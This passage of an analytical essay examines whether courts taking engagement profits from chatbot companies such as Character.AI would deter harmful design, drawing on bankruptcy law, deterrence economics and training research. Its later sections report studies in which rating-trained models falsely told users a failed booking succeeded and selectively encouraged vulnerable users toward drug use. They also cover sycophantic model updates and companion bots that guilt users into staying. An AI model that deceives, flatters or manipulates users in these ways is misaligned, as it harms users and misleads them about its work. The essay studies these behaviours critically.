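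States can usually continue a consumer protection suit while a company is in bankruptcy, and they can enforce an injunction, but they can't collect a money judgment outside the bankruptcy. Bankruptcy is therefore less of an obstacle to Pennsylvania's case, which relies on a state power to stop unlicensed medical practice, than to Kentucky's claim to profits.

### The sale of the models and the chats

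Forty attorneys general filed a notice on October 14 asking for privacy and safety protections in any sale, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) explains that the notice reserved the states' right to object later but was not itself an objection.

In November, 42 attorneys general objected to a plan to sell Character.AI users' chat histories. The plan, described in the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026), covers more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The buyer would not have to follow the company's privacy policies or honor requests to delete data. Character Technologies had told users that it did not sell their personal information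 for money.

The company announced the auction results on December 2 in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a new company backed by the investment firm Octave Advisors, won the app, the brand and the AI models. Adults' accounts and chat histories would move to the new owner, but those of users under 18 would not. The company said it was selling the app to a new operator, and denied that it was selling user data to a data buyer. Disney would get some of the company's legal claims and a non-exclusive license to some of its intellectual property. The court scheduled a hearing on both sales for December 7 and 8.

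Creditors have reason to care which legal claims Disney gets, because suits against a failed company's former managers can raise money. The trustee of CaaStle, a fashion software company, recently won approval for a $3.5 million settlement with the company's former directors and officers, according to Law360's *CaaStle Approved For $3.5M Settlement With Ex-Leadership*.

Character Technologies wants to sell its assets free of other people's claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Anyone with a claim for past wrongs could then seek payment only from the sale money, not from the buyer. In 2003 the appeals court that covers Delaware allowed American Airlines to buy TWA's assets free of employees' discrimination claims. The new owner of Character A.I. would have to obey the law in future, but it could probably keep whatever the models had learned from users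 without paying those users.

A judge can attach conditions to such a sale. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt, several states agreed not to oppose its sale in return for safeguards, including a permanent right for customers to delete their genetic data, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. A state that wanted Character A.I.'s models destroyed would probably have needed an order requiring that before the sale.

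### A start-up that expects to be gone

Suppose the founders of a companion app can sell it for $300 million, or for $400 million if they tune it to keep people talking. Users sue, and three years after the sale a court finds that the tuning was wrongful and awards them $50 million. If the buyer purchased the whole company and inherited its liabilities, it should have anticipated the claim and paid less. The prospect of disgorgement would then reduce what the founders earned from the design.

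But a buyer can license the model and hire the staff, leaving the old company to face the lawsuits. If that company has $10 million left when the court rules against it, the users get at most $10 million and the previous owners keep the extra $100 million. Google's deal with Character Technologies was structured this way, although families also sued Google. Two years later, Disney hired 66 of the company's 86 employees and bid for a license.

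Disgorgement has even less influence on a start-up that seems likely to fail. If it fails, its investors will lose their money whether or not users win a judgment, so they have little reason to give up a design that might attract a buyer before then. Fear of lawsuits can still hurt such a company long before any judgment, as it did when Character Technologies needed new investors. But those investors had reason to worry about injury claims and regulators even if nobody sought the company's profits.

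Claims against founders personally would do more to change a start-up's incentives, provided that users could prove the founders took part in the wrong and could trace some of the founders' gains to it. Otherwise, disgorgement mainly threatens companies that expect to be solvent when the judgment arrives, and start-ups that depend on rapid growth often don't expect to be.

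## Whether taking the gain deters when many wrongs go unpunished

Even a company with plenty of cash may keep a wrongful profit, because its users may not find out what it did, or may sue and lose. If the company expects to get away with a wrong most of the time, the risk of occasionally handing back the profit may not deter it.

### What the company expects to keep

Suppose a company gains G from a wrong, and let p be the recovery probability, the chance that someone sues the company, wins and collects. If a successful claimant takes exactly G, the company expects to pay p × G and keep (1 − p) × G, so it expects to profit from the wrong unless p is 1.

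In the earlier worked example, a chatbot company made $30 million from wrongful features. Suppose there is a 50% chance that anyone sues, a 50% chance that the plaintiff then wins, and an 80% chance that a winning plaintiff collects. The company then has a 20% chance of having to pay, so it expects to pay $6 million and keep $24 million. Even if it were certain to pay, it would only break even, apart from its legal bills and any bad publicity.

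To remove the expected gain, a court would have to award G/p, the gain divided by the probability that the company has to pay, which here is $150 million. A company that pays $150 million one time in five pays $30 million on average, which equals its gain.

The right multiple of the gain depends on how easy the wrong is to discover. Anyone can see a false advertisement, but outsiders may never learn that a company tuned its chatbot on private messages. Suppose each wrong earned the company $30 million. If the chance of punishment were 90% for the advertisement, the award should be about $33 million. If it were 5% for the messages, the award should be $600 million. A judge would have to guess this chance, and guessing 40% when the truth is 20% would make the award half as large as it should be.

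Disgorgement can't supply the larger sum anyway, because it stops at the profit, and $120 million of the $150 million would be a penalty.

The formula leaves out one advantage of disgorgement, which is that it may raise p. Diffuse harms may cost too much to prove in a damages suit, as Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan point out, but a $30 million claim is large enough to cover the legal fees. If disgorgement raised p from zero to 20%, the wrong would still be profitable, but a company already nervous about bad publicity might decide against it.

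### Charging for the harm instead

Economists have another objection to disgorgement, which applies even if every wrongdoer gets caught. In *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim*, Polinsky and Shavell (1993) compare a rule that charges wrongdoers for the harm they cause with one that takes their gain. If courts measure both amounts exactly, either rule deters an act that does more harm than it earns, because the wrongdoer would lose money under the harm rule and only break even under the gain rule.

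But courts make mistakes. Suppose a chatbot design earns $30 million, does $100 million of harm, and is certain to lead to a successful claim. If the court awards damages for the harm but underestimates it by 10%, the company pays $90 million and loses $60 million overall. If the court instead takes the gain but underestimates it by 10%, the company pays $27 million and keeps $3 million, so it has a reason to use the design even if the harm is $1 billion.

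Polinsky and Shavell illustrate this with a million hypothetical people, each deciding whether to commit a harmful act. Their gains and the resulting harms vary independently from $1 to $100, and they pay only if a court finds that the harm exceeded the gain. With perfect courts, the acts that go ahead produce $16.665 million more in gains than in harms. If courts can be wrong by up to $1 in measuring either amount, that surplus falls by 32% under the gain rule and by less than 1% under the harm rule. The gain rule does badly even if courts measure gains much more accurately than harms. With errors of up to $25 for harm and $1 for gain, the surplus falls by 35% under the gain rule and 4% under the harm rule.

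The people in this example know in advance which way the court will err, which no real company does. But Polinsky and Shavell show that the harm rule also does better when people don't know.

Estimating engagement profits to within 10% would be a good result. In the worked example on measurement, changing one assumption at a time produced estimates of attributable profit ranging from $7.8 million to $48 million. In *Rodriguez v. Google*, the users claimed $2.36 billion in disgorgement, and the judge awarded none.

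The argument is weaker when a court deliberately favors one side, because Polinsky and Shavell assume that errors average out to zero. In the *Letty Lynton* case, Judge Hand chose a figure that favored the playwrights wherever there was reasonable doubt. If experts put a company's profit between $27 million and $33 million and the judge picks $33 million, the company has no reason to hope for an underestimate. Polinsky and Shavell themselves suggest a similar approach, charging the gain plus an extra amount to cover mistakes. Such an award could still be smaller than the harm, so they think it might also cost less to administer. They cite research that found nearly a dollar of legal fees and related expenses for every dollar defendants paid in tort cases other than car accidents.

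Polinsky and Shavell raise a separate problem with acts that only sometimes cause harm. Suppose an act earns $100 and has a 50% chance of causing $500 of harm. If a court can act only when harm occurs, the gain rule costs the wrongdoer $50 on average, too little to deter anyone, while the harm rule costs $250. This is a serious objection to disgorgement for negligence, where a claimant has to prove an injury. It matters much less for an invasion of privacy, because the wrong is complete whether or not the user suffers a loss.

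### When nobody can measure the harm

Supporters of disgorgement answer that courts often can't measure the harm. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that a court may find it easier to calculate what a factory saved by not installing pollution controls than to value its neighbors' illnesses. But they still often prefer a rough estimate of the harm, because if the harm is much greater than the gain, even a poor estimate will probably be large enough to deter.

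That works only if the court's estimate of the harm exceeds the gain. If users can prove only $10 million of the $100 million in harm, the company pays $10 million and keeps $20 million of its gain. Under the gain rule, a court that underestimated the gain by 10% would have left the company $3 million.

The harm rule also does not correct for a low probability of recovery, as the table shows for a design that earns $30 million and causes $100 million of harm.

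| What the company pays if it loses | Amount | Expected payment if p is 20% | When the design stops being profitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its profit | $30 million | $6 million | When p reaches 100% |
| All the harm | $100 million | $20 million | When p reaches 30% |
| The tenth of the harm that users can prove | $10 million | $2 million | Never |
| Its profit plus a $120 million penalty | $150 million | $30 million | When p reaches 20% |

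A claimant who can choose between damages and disgorgement should therefore ask for whichever is larger. That will usually be damages when a few users are badly injured, but it may well be disgorgement when millions of users each lost a little sleep.

Another reply is that some conduct isn't worth preserving, so the law needn't worry about deterring too much of it. Nobody would miss a feature that tells a lonely 12-year-old that the chatbot will be hurt if he logs off. It would be a waste, though, to close an AI language tutor that earns $30 million and costs its users $5 million in lost sleep. If the law made companies pay for every harm, whether or not they were at fault, a harm rule would charge the tutor's owner $5 million and the tutor would stay open. A gain rule would take the whole $30 million, and the tutor would close.

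A warmer tone falls somewhere between the tutor and the guilt trip. The Restatement generally limits disgorgement to conscious wrongdoers, which gives useful products some protection, but the limit doesn't depend on a design's value. For example, a company might knowingly misuse private messages to build a feature that most of its users love.

### A chemical company's calculation

A late payment also costs a company less than a prompt one, because the company can use the money in the meantime. The chemical company DuPont is an unusually well-documented example. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2026) used internal documents disclosed in lawsuits to reconstruct a decision DuPont made in 1984.

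DuPont used a chemical called PFOA to make Teflon. By 1984 its staff knew that PFOA was toxic, didn't break down in the environment and built up in human blood. They had also just found it in drinking water near a plant in West Virginia. Managers met to decide whether to stop using it, burn the waste, or carry on as before. An incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, which Shapira and Zingales value at $18.8 million in 1984 terms. DuPont carried on without one and more than doubled production.

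DuPont eventually agreed to pay more than $1.1 billion, mostly in 2005 and 2017. Shapira and Zingales discounted those payments to their 1984 value at 9.8% a year, the interest rate on US Treasury bills at the time, which reduced the total to about $100 million. The largest payment, $670 million in 2017, came 33 years after the decision and was worth about $31 million in 1984. Setting aside any damage to its reputation, DuPont would have found the incinerator worthwhile only if it thought the chance of having to pay was above 19%.

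Shapira and Zingales argue that the chance must have looked smaller than that. DuPont was caught partly because a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies agreed to sue one, and partly because employees in the early days of email didn't realize the company's servers kept their messages. But this is an inference, since the documents record the options and the cost of the incinerator, and Shapira and Zingales acknowledge they can't confirm what probability the managers had in mind.

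Whether disgorgement alone would have deterred DuPont depends on what counts as the gain. If the wrong was failing to burn the waste, the gain was the $18.8 million DuPont saved, and having to give that up would have deterred the company only if it was certain to pay. If the wrong was using PFOA at all, the gain was the profit from Teflon, which Shapira and Zingales value at about $1.1 billion in 1984 terms. Even a 2% chance of losing that much would have justified building the incinerator. A broad definition of the gain can therefore make up for a low chance of recovery, but it does so by taking money the company could have earned lawfully.

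### Interest, insurance and bonuses

The same arithmetic applies to a chatbot company. Suppose it earns $30 million from a wrongful design, can invest the money at 10% a year, and knows that a court will take $30 million in six years. Setting aside about $17 million now would cover that payment, leaving the company $13 million ahead. Six years is realistic, since *Rodriguez v. Google* took five years to reach a verdict and is now on appeal.

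Courts can add prejudgment interest. At 4% a year, the company would owe about $38 million after six years. It could cover that by setting aside about $21 million now, and would still be almost $9 million ahead. The interest rate has to match what the company earned on the money to remove this advantage. Shapira and Zingales propose redesigning prejudgment interest, among other changes.

Insurance could weaken the threat further. An insurer that understood the risk in the earlier example would charge at least the expected payment of $6 million, so the company would face about the same average cost as before. But an insurer that can't tell a wrongful design from an ordinary one might charge every chatbot company $1 million. The company with the wrongful design would then pay much less than its expected liability, and its competitors' premiums would cover part of the difference. Some American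 courts refuse to enforce insurance for the return of wrongful gains, which would give disgorgement an advantage over ordinary damages.

The people who choose a design may also never feel the consequences. In 1984 DuPont tied its directors' incentive plan to the company's earnings, and its executives held options on about 1.5 million shares. By the time the pollution became news, the people involved had died, retired or escaped mention in the press. Chatbot companies change much faster than DuPont did. A product manager who receives 1% of a design's extra profit would get $300,000 this year. If a court takes the profit from the company six years later, she may well be working somewhere else, and she keeps her bonus unless her contract says otherwise.

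### Larger penalties or better odds of getting caught

Civil penalties or punitive damages could supply the $120 million that disgorgement leaves out. A legislature could tell courts to consider the chance that a wrongdoer escapes punishment. Shapira and Zingales doubt that judges and juries do so now. They write that juries tend to look at how rich the defendant is and often hesitate to impose a disproportionate penalty. When a jury had to decide how much to punish DuPont, the plaintiffs called a single expert, who testified about how much money the company made per minute, which doesn't show how likely DuPont had been to escape punishment.

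Larger penalties also give a company more reason to hide what it knows. DuPont kept using PFOA even after it came to see the chemical as its "number one legal issue". A company lawyer held workshops on what employees should not write down, and executives put off further studies until someone sued. A chatbot company afraid of a $150 million award could likewise stop testing whether its designs hurt people. If that cut p from 20% to 10%, the award would have to double to $300 million to have the same effect. If p kept falling, the award needed would eventually exceed what the company could pay.

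But larger awards can also increase enforcement by attracting lawyers. This is consistent with Scholz's finding that privacy enforcement rises with the availability of punitive damages. Nobody has shown which effect would be stronger for chatbots.

Shapira and Zingales would rather raise the odds of detection. Under the False Claims Act, a person who knows of a fraud against the US government can sue on its behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. They propose a similar law for pollution. One DuPont employee later explained his silence by saying, "I wasn't about to go against the paycheck that supported my family." Under a similar law for AI companies, an engineer who exposed the misuse of private messages could receive $4.5 million, or 15% of a $30 million award. If such rewards raised p from 20% to 60%, the award needed to remove the gain would fall from $150 million to $50 million.

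### The $280 billion tobacco claim

In 2005 the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, considered whether taking past profits prevents future wrongs. The US government had sued the major cigarette companies in 1999 under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), a 1970 law aimed at organized crime. It alleged that the companies had spent decades deceiving the public about the dangers of smoking and marketing cigarettes to children, and it asked for $280 billion.

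The government's experts reached that figure by identifying everyone who had been smoking at least five cigarettes a day when they turned 21. They added up the companies' revenue from these people over about 30 years, subtracted direct costs and adjusted for the time value of money. They didn't try to separate out the people who would have smoked anyway, although government experts admitted it was very likely that some people under 21 would have smoked regularly even without the alleged violations.

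RICO lets a judge issue orders to "prevent and restrain" violations. The appeals court held by two votes to one that this doesn't include disgorgement, so it never decided whether $280 billion was the right amount. In the majority opinion, reprinted in the Department of Justice's *Appendix to the Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Judge Sentelle pointed out that the orders the statute lists, such as making someone sell a business or dissolving it, all concern future conduct. He called disgorgement "quintessentially backward-looking" because it depends on what a defendant has already earned. He accepted that it may discourage violations by making them unprofitable, but argued that on that reasoning the statute would allow any remedy that hurts the defendant.

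Judge Williams agreed and added an argument about incentives. He thought companies obey the law because of a general rule that wrongdoers pay, and that no single award makes a noticeable difference. If one judgment in a million were randomly excused, he argued, nobody would behave differently. He thought a judge could do more to control the future conduct of a company already in court by setting severe penalties for its next violation and requiring it to disclose what it is doing.

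Judge Tatel dissented, relying on a 1946 decision about illegal rents in which the Supreme Court reasoned that people who have to give back illegal gains may be more likely to obey the law in future. He also thought the trial judge should decide, as a question of fact, whether disgorgement would restrain the cigarette companies. An expert for the companies had argued that giving up past profits doesn't affect the return on future misconduct. The government's economist, Franklin Fisher, had answered that paying would change the return the companies expected.

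The companies' expert would be right if everyone already knew the recovery probability, but companies have to estimate it, partly from what happens to them and their competitors. A company that had to give up several years' profit would probably raise its estimate. Williams himself accepted that courts must make awards for the rule to be credible. Ruling out disgorgement for a whole class of cases is very different from excusing one judgment in a million.

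His point about companies already in court is stronger. If a judge has ordered a chatbot company to open its test results to an inspector and pay a fixed sum for each violation, the chance of catching the next violation may be close to 100%. The order does much less to deter competitors that nobody has sued.

The Supreme Court declined to review the ruling, which concerned RICO and so doesn't prevent disgorgement under other laws. The rest of the lawsuit went to trial, and in 2006 the trial judge found that the companies had violated RICO and were reasonably likely to do so again, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, et al*. By then the companies had already signed a major settlement with the states, so in the judge's view the settlement had not removed the risk of further violations.

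### What happened to companies' behavior

The ideal study would compare companies that faced disgorgement with similar companies that did not. The closest evidence comes from securities law and is limited. Most of it concerns SEC enforcement as a whole, so the effect of disgorgement can't be separated from that of other penalties.

One study, described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How SEC Enforcement Affects Insider Leakage* (2020), looked for signs that company insiders were leaking news before it became public. The researchers used correlations in market data to estimate how much informed trading came before quarterly earnings announcements by S&P 500 companies from 1995 to 2015, then checked whether it fell after SEC enforcement actions. They found a significant and immediate deterrent effect. Earlier research had generally used the SEC's resources as a proxy for enforcement, so using actual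 cases was an improvement.

This gives some support to the idea that companies and their employees respond to enforcement. But an SEC case can bring fines, publicity and the loss of a career as well as disgorgement, and any of these might have caused the change. Insider trading is also a poor match for engagement optimization. People in finance know that insider trading is illegal, and a suspicious trade the day before an announcement leaves a record that investigators can find.

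CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Assessing the SEC’s Role As Enforcer Against Financial Misconduct* reports less encouraging results from an economic model of earnings management, in which executives adjust their accounts to make results look better. In the model, earnings management responded only modestly to changes in the SEC's own enforcement costs, so a larger budget for the agency might have a limited effect. A uniform schedule of penalties raised the cost of enforcement and barely changed what companies did. These findings depend on how well the model describes real companies, but earnings management is probably closer to engagement optimization than insider trading is, because its legal and illegal versions can look much alike.

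A third study bears more directly on disgorgement. In *Kokesh v. SEC* (2017), the Supreme Court held that SEC disgorgement was a penalty and therefore subject to a five-year time limit. Velikonja (2020), in *Public Enforcement After Kokesh*, analyzed more than 8,000 SEC enforcement actions filed between 2010 and 2018 and found that the ruling put between 20% and 80% of the agency's disgorgement at risk, depending on how broadly lower courts read it. Velikonja still concluded that the ruling would not substantially weaken the SEC's ability to deter misconduct, although it would change settlement negotiations. If that is right, disgorgement may add fairly little for an agency that has other ways to punish. But the study did not measure how companies behaved once the threat of disgorgement shrank.

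Researchers may be able to study that kind of change using *AMG*, the 2021 decision that stopped the Federal Trade Commission from getting refunds or disgorgement through section 13(b). If companies then deceived consumers more often in areas where the agency had relied on that section, that would be evidence that the threat of these remedies had deterred them. Researchers would have to separate the ruling's effect from everything else that changed after 2021, including the agency's own priorities.

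In 2004 and 2005, DuPont agreed to settlements over PFOA worth more than $470 million, including the cost of medical monitoring and a scientific study. It kept using the chemical for years afterward, but had stopped by 2013, shortly after the study linked PFOA to six diseases. This is only one case, and the settlements may have contributed to the decision to stop, but the timing suggests that the study's findings, and the thousands of injury claims they supported, mattered more.

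## Whether lower profits from engagement would change how models are trained

Engineers train chatbots using scores, which don't usually include profit. Even if courts could reliably take the profits from engagement optimization, a company would still have to respond by changing those scores, how it chooses between versions, or the product's features. Some of the ways a model comes to be optimized for engagement depend heavily on what the company earns, but others would probably remain even if it earned nothing.

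### Training on what users do

The most direct method of optimizing a chatbot for engagement is to reward it for keeping people talking. Chai Research, which runs an app where people chat with invented friends, mentors and fictional characters, did this openly. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) explain in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* that the company started with a language model tuned on novels, because tuning it on ordinary dialogue had made it bland. At each turn the chatbot drafted four replies, a small reward model scored them, and the user saw the one with the highest score.

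The reward model was trained on users' past behavior. One version predicted whether the user would send another message. A second predicted whether the user would accept the reply instead of pressing a button for a new one, and a third predicted both. Chai tested each version on a separate group of new users for 30 days and compared these groups with one whose chatbot had no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users still active on day 30 |
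|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The middle row shows a problem with banning engagement rewards. Whether a user accepts a reply looks like a measure of quality, and rewarding acceptance barely lengthened conversations, but it did twice as much to bring people back as rewarding longer conversations. People may have come back because the replies were better. A company could drop every reward for length, train only on whether people were satisfied with the replies, and end up with more loyal users than before.

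The frequency and length of sessions can even be inversely related. Among users of Zo, an older Microsoft chatbot, those who started the most sessions had shorter ones, and those with the longest sessions started fewer, according to *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024). A rule against prolonging conversations could therefore fail to cover a design that brings someone back ten times a day.

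Chai's method was easy to undo because it left the chatbot itself unchanged. The company could switch off the reward model, and the difference in revenue between users with and without it would be a fair estimate of the revenue it added. Irvine and colleagues planned to later retrain the chatbot on the reward model's scores, after which switching off the reward model would no longer undo the optimization for engagement.

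### Training on what users like

Developers can also train on ratings, such as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a reply. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using a small Meta model that already had safety training. In each round, simulated users talked to the model and rated it, and the researchers retrained it on the ratings. In one scenario, the model had to book a ticket with a tool that failed. The simulated users disliked hearing about errors, and the model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through.

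In another scenario, users wanted encouragement to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Even when only 2% of users rewarded the model for encouraging them, it learned to identify those users from hints in their background and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Adding safety training barely reduced the harmful behavior but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Filtering the training conversations with another model worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

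These users were language models, and the researchers had described the vulnerable ones as gullible or overdependent, so the experiment can't tell us how often real training leads to manipulation. But it does show that training on user ratings can teach a model to manipulate users even when no one profits from it.

The profit from targeting so few people would also be small. Suppose 2% of Character A.I.'s 12 million monthly users were vulnerable in this way, and each brought in the average 44 cents a month. The company would take in about $106,000 a month from them, before costs. Damages for their injuries could be much larger, but losing that $106,000 would hardly affect a company with $5.3 million in monthly revenue, however badly its chatbot harmed those users.

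A milder case occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like a reply. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The updated model validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after release.

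### Choosing the version people come back to

OpenAI had trained many candidates for that update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, interviewed more than 40 current and former employees about how the company chose one. It narrowed the candidates to a handful that scored well on intelligence and safety, then tried them on some users in A/B tests. Users preferred the answers from one version, which employees called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees.

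The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the version called HH was too eager to flatter people and keep the conversation going, but OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI acknowledges that it put good test results ahead of its testers' doubts, although it lists "usage patterns" as only one of several things it measured.

Selection like this can optimize for engagement without any engagement reward in training. Suppose a developer trains ten versions purely for correctness and safety, and small differences in training make some warmer or more talkative. If the developer always releases the version that brings the most people back, the product will move toward engagement over several updates.

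A claimant may find such a choice easier to prove than a training objective, because the company has test results for the versions it rejected and somebody made the decision. But the company's best defense is that people liked the answers, as they did with HH.

### Goodbyes and other features

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had a language model play the user, chat briefly and announce that it was leaving, 200 times on each app. On five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used guilt, curiosity or some other emotional pressure to delay the exit. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, Flourish, never did this. It is a wellness app that operates as a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose.

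Flourish was also the only one of the six that sold no premium extras, which fits the theory that money drives the behavior. The other five fit it less well. Chai carried advertising and had experimented with engagement rewards, yet it pressured users least often of the five. Replika had no advertising and pressured users in 31% of replies. The audit also can't show that anyone intended the replies. A model tuned on novels, as Chai's was in 2023, might produce clingy characters because novels contain many of them.

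The same researchers then tested the effect of such replies by asking 1,161 adults to talk to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and say goodbye. After a polite farewell, people stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. If the chatbot said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they left, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The researchers traced the extra use to curiosity and, with pushier replies, to anger, and found no sign that enjoyment explained it. In a sample of people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, three quarters repeated that they wanted to go.

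This is a very clear case of unwanted engagement, but it earns almost nothing directly. At Character A.I.'s average revenue and costs in 2026, another 82 seconds of chat would bring in less than a fiftieth of a cent and cost slightly more in computing. The company would gain only if the tactic brought people back or persuaded them to pay, and it may instead drive them away. In a final experiment, manipulative goodbyes made people more inclined to quit the app and to think the company legally liable.

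Logs of real conversations contain a similar pattern. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation ran more than twice as long on average. This is a correlation, and people who are already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely to express romantic interest.

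OpenAI says ChatGPT's memory of past conversations has made the effects of sycophancy worse in some cases, but says it has no evidence that memory does this in general.

### Flattery without a profit motive

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people. Most read advice about an imaginary dispute, and 800 discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Participants rated replies that took their side 9% to 15% higher in quality than replies that didn't, and rated their likelihood of returning for similar advice 13% higher. They also became less willing to apologize or make amends. Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to curb sycophancy, because it encourages people to adopt and use their products.

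In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) let 500 people talk to three unlabeled chatbots, one that affirmed the user's views, one that was neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the affirming one, often saying that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. In a separate three-week trial with 1,364 people, those who used the affirming chatbot felt increasingly understood by it, even though it kept no memory between conversations. They were also less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people who used the neutral one.

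A charity that trained a chatbot on these people's ratings would probably also end up with one that flatters users. Taking away profit would not remove the pressure to flatter, because that pressure comes from the ratings.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found less demand for flattery. They had 1,500 people make decisions such as how to invest money or how much to share, some of them after talking to a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot already favored whatever the user was inclined to do. When the researchers instructed it to be more sycophantic, people found it less useful and less enjoyable. There was also weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again. The researchers also sent the experiment's opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and saw no clear trend toward more sycophancy over time.

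These results conflict less than they seem to, because Cheng and colleagues compared agreement with disapproval, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary amount of flattery with a larger one. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people may already be getting about as much flattery as they want. The settings also differ. Someone who has just fought with a sister probably wants support more than someone forecasting the stock market does. None of the three studies tracked whether paying customers renewed.

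If people like roughly the current amount of flattery, a developer has little to gain by adding more but could lose users by removing it. Disgorgement is poorly suited to this situation because a court could take the profit from users who stay for the flattery only if ordinary agreeableness were a legal wrong, which would be very hard to establish.

### What taking the profit would change

The threat of disgorgement would probably be most effective against separate features, such as a notification that makes users feel guilty, because a manager can find out what the feature earns and quickly remove it. An explicit reward for longer conversations is also a good target, since a company that uses one has written that objective into its code. Selection between model versions is harder to target, because the same version may be both the most useful and the one users return to most often. Ratings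 are the hardest to target, because a developer can collect them sincerely to improve its answers.

Retraining also costs money, which gives a company a reason to leave a profitable model alone. In the earlier example, a new version raised annual profit by $50 million, with $30 million caused by wrongful features and $20 million by useful ones. Suppose one model contains both kinds of features, and retraining it without the wrongful ones would cost $3 million.

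| The company's choice | If a court is certain to take the $30 million | If the chance is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the model and risk a claim | $20 million | $44 million |
| Retrain without the wrongful part | $17 million | $17 million |

Even a company certain to pay would do slightly better by keeping the model and handing over the profit. Legal fees or a penalty of more than $3 million would reverse that. If the chance of paying were 20%, the fees or penalty would have to be much larger.

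The calculation would be different if the company discovered the problem before training, when a better objective might cost nothing extra. OpenAI made early discovery more likely by publicly describing what went wrong in April 2025, since other developers now know that ratings can push a model toward flattery. They will also find it harder to claim they were unaware of the problem.

### How a company could keep the profit

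A company under legal threat might change the measure it reports and leave the product much as it was. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) says that the company doesn't judge success by time spent or clicks and cares more about whether people finish what they came to do. It adds that the company pays attention to whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. Coming back to fix another spreadsheet reasonably suggests that, but HH also did well on return visits. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in a month-long study of 981 people that OpenAI ran with MIT, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This may simply be because unhappy people use it more.

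A company might also replace crude tactics with subtle ones. In the goodbye experiment, the chatbot kept people talking longest when it promised one more thing to say. Only 4.1% of the people who kept talking after that promise reacted negatively, compared with 32.6% when the chatbot pretended to grab the user's arm. A developer worried about lawsuits would drop the arm-grabbing first, but could keep the promise of more to say, which works better and which a jury might find harmless.

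A company that wanted to avoid creating evidence of its profit couldn't easily give up A/B tests, because it needs them to catch bad releases. But it could record only ratings and not revenue, and it might publish less. Chai described its engagement experiments in detail and released anonymized conversations for other researchers, which a company expecting a claim would be unlikely to do.

Some companies already resist disclosure. Garcia (2025), in *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, told a Senate subcommittee that she could not read her son's last messages because Character Technologies had called them trade secrets. The claim kept the messages from her and the public, but not out of the lawsuit, since her lawyers had seen them.

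Changing the disclosures is cheaper still, as Google's revised privacy notice suggests. A chatbot company could add a line to its terms saying that the model adapts its tone to keep conversations going. This might defeat a deception claim without helping users much. In one of the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people trusted advice less when they thought it came from an AI, but sycophantic advice swayed them just as strongly.

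Excluding minors from a chatbot would remove the claimants with the strongest legal position. It would protect those children if the company could identify them, but leave the chatbot unchanged for everyone else. At Character Technologies, minors held only about a tenth of the registered US accounts.

A company could also give up advertising and rely on subscriptions. That would weaken the link between income and time spent, but continued use would still be valuable. In the model of chatbot advertising in *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), a company should show an ad only when the ad earns more than the long-term value of an ad-free answer, which includes the chance that the user stays and later subscribes. Under a flat fee, the most profitable customer may be someone who sends few messages but is too attached to cancel. Companion apps charge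 for attachment more directly. Users interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) described limits on how much they could talk, which the study treats as a way for apps to make money from continued interaction.

Replacing advertising with subscriptions could leave people who can't or won't pay without access. Ji, Xu and Feng (2026), in *Monetizing Intelligence*, analyze a chatbot company with no competitors that can sell subscriptions, show ads or do both. Without ads, the company offers nothing useful to the people who value the service least, because a good cheap plan would draw other customers away from expensive ones. Ads can make those people profitable to serve. Ji and colleagues find that a moderate limit on advertising can leave consumers better off overall than either a ban or no limit. Their model assumes that ads make the service less useful but doesn't include compulsive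 use, so it can't be used to judge whether the free service would be good for people.

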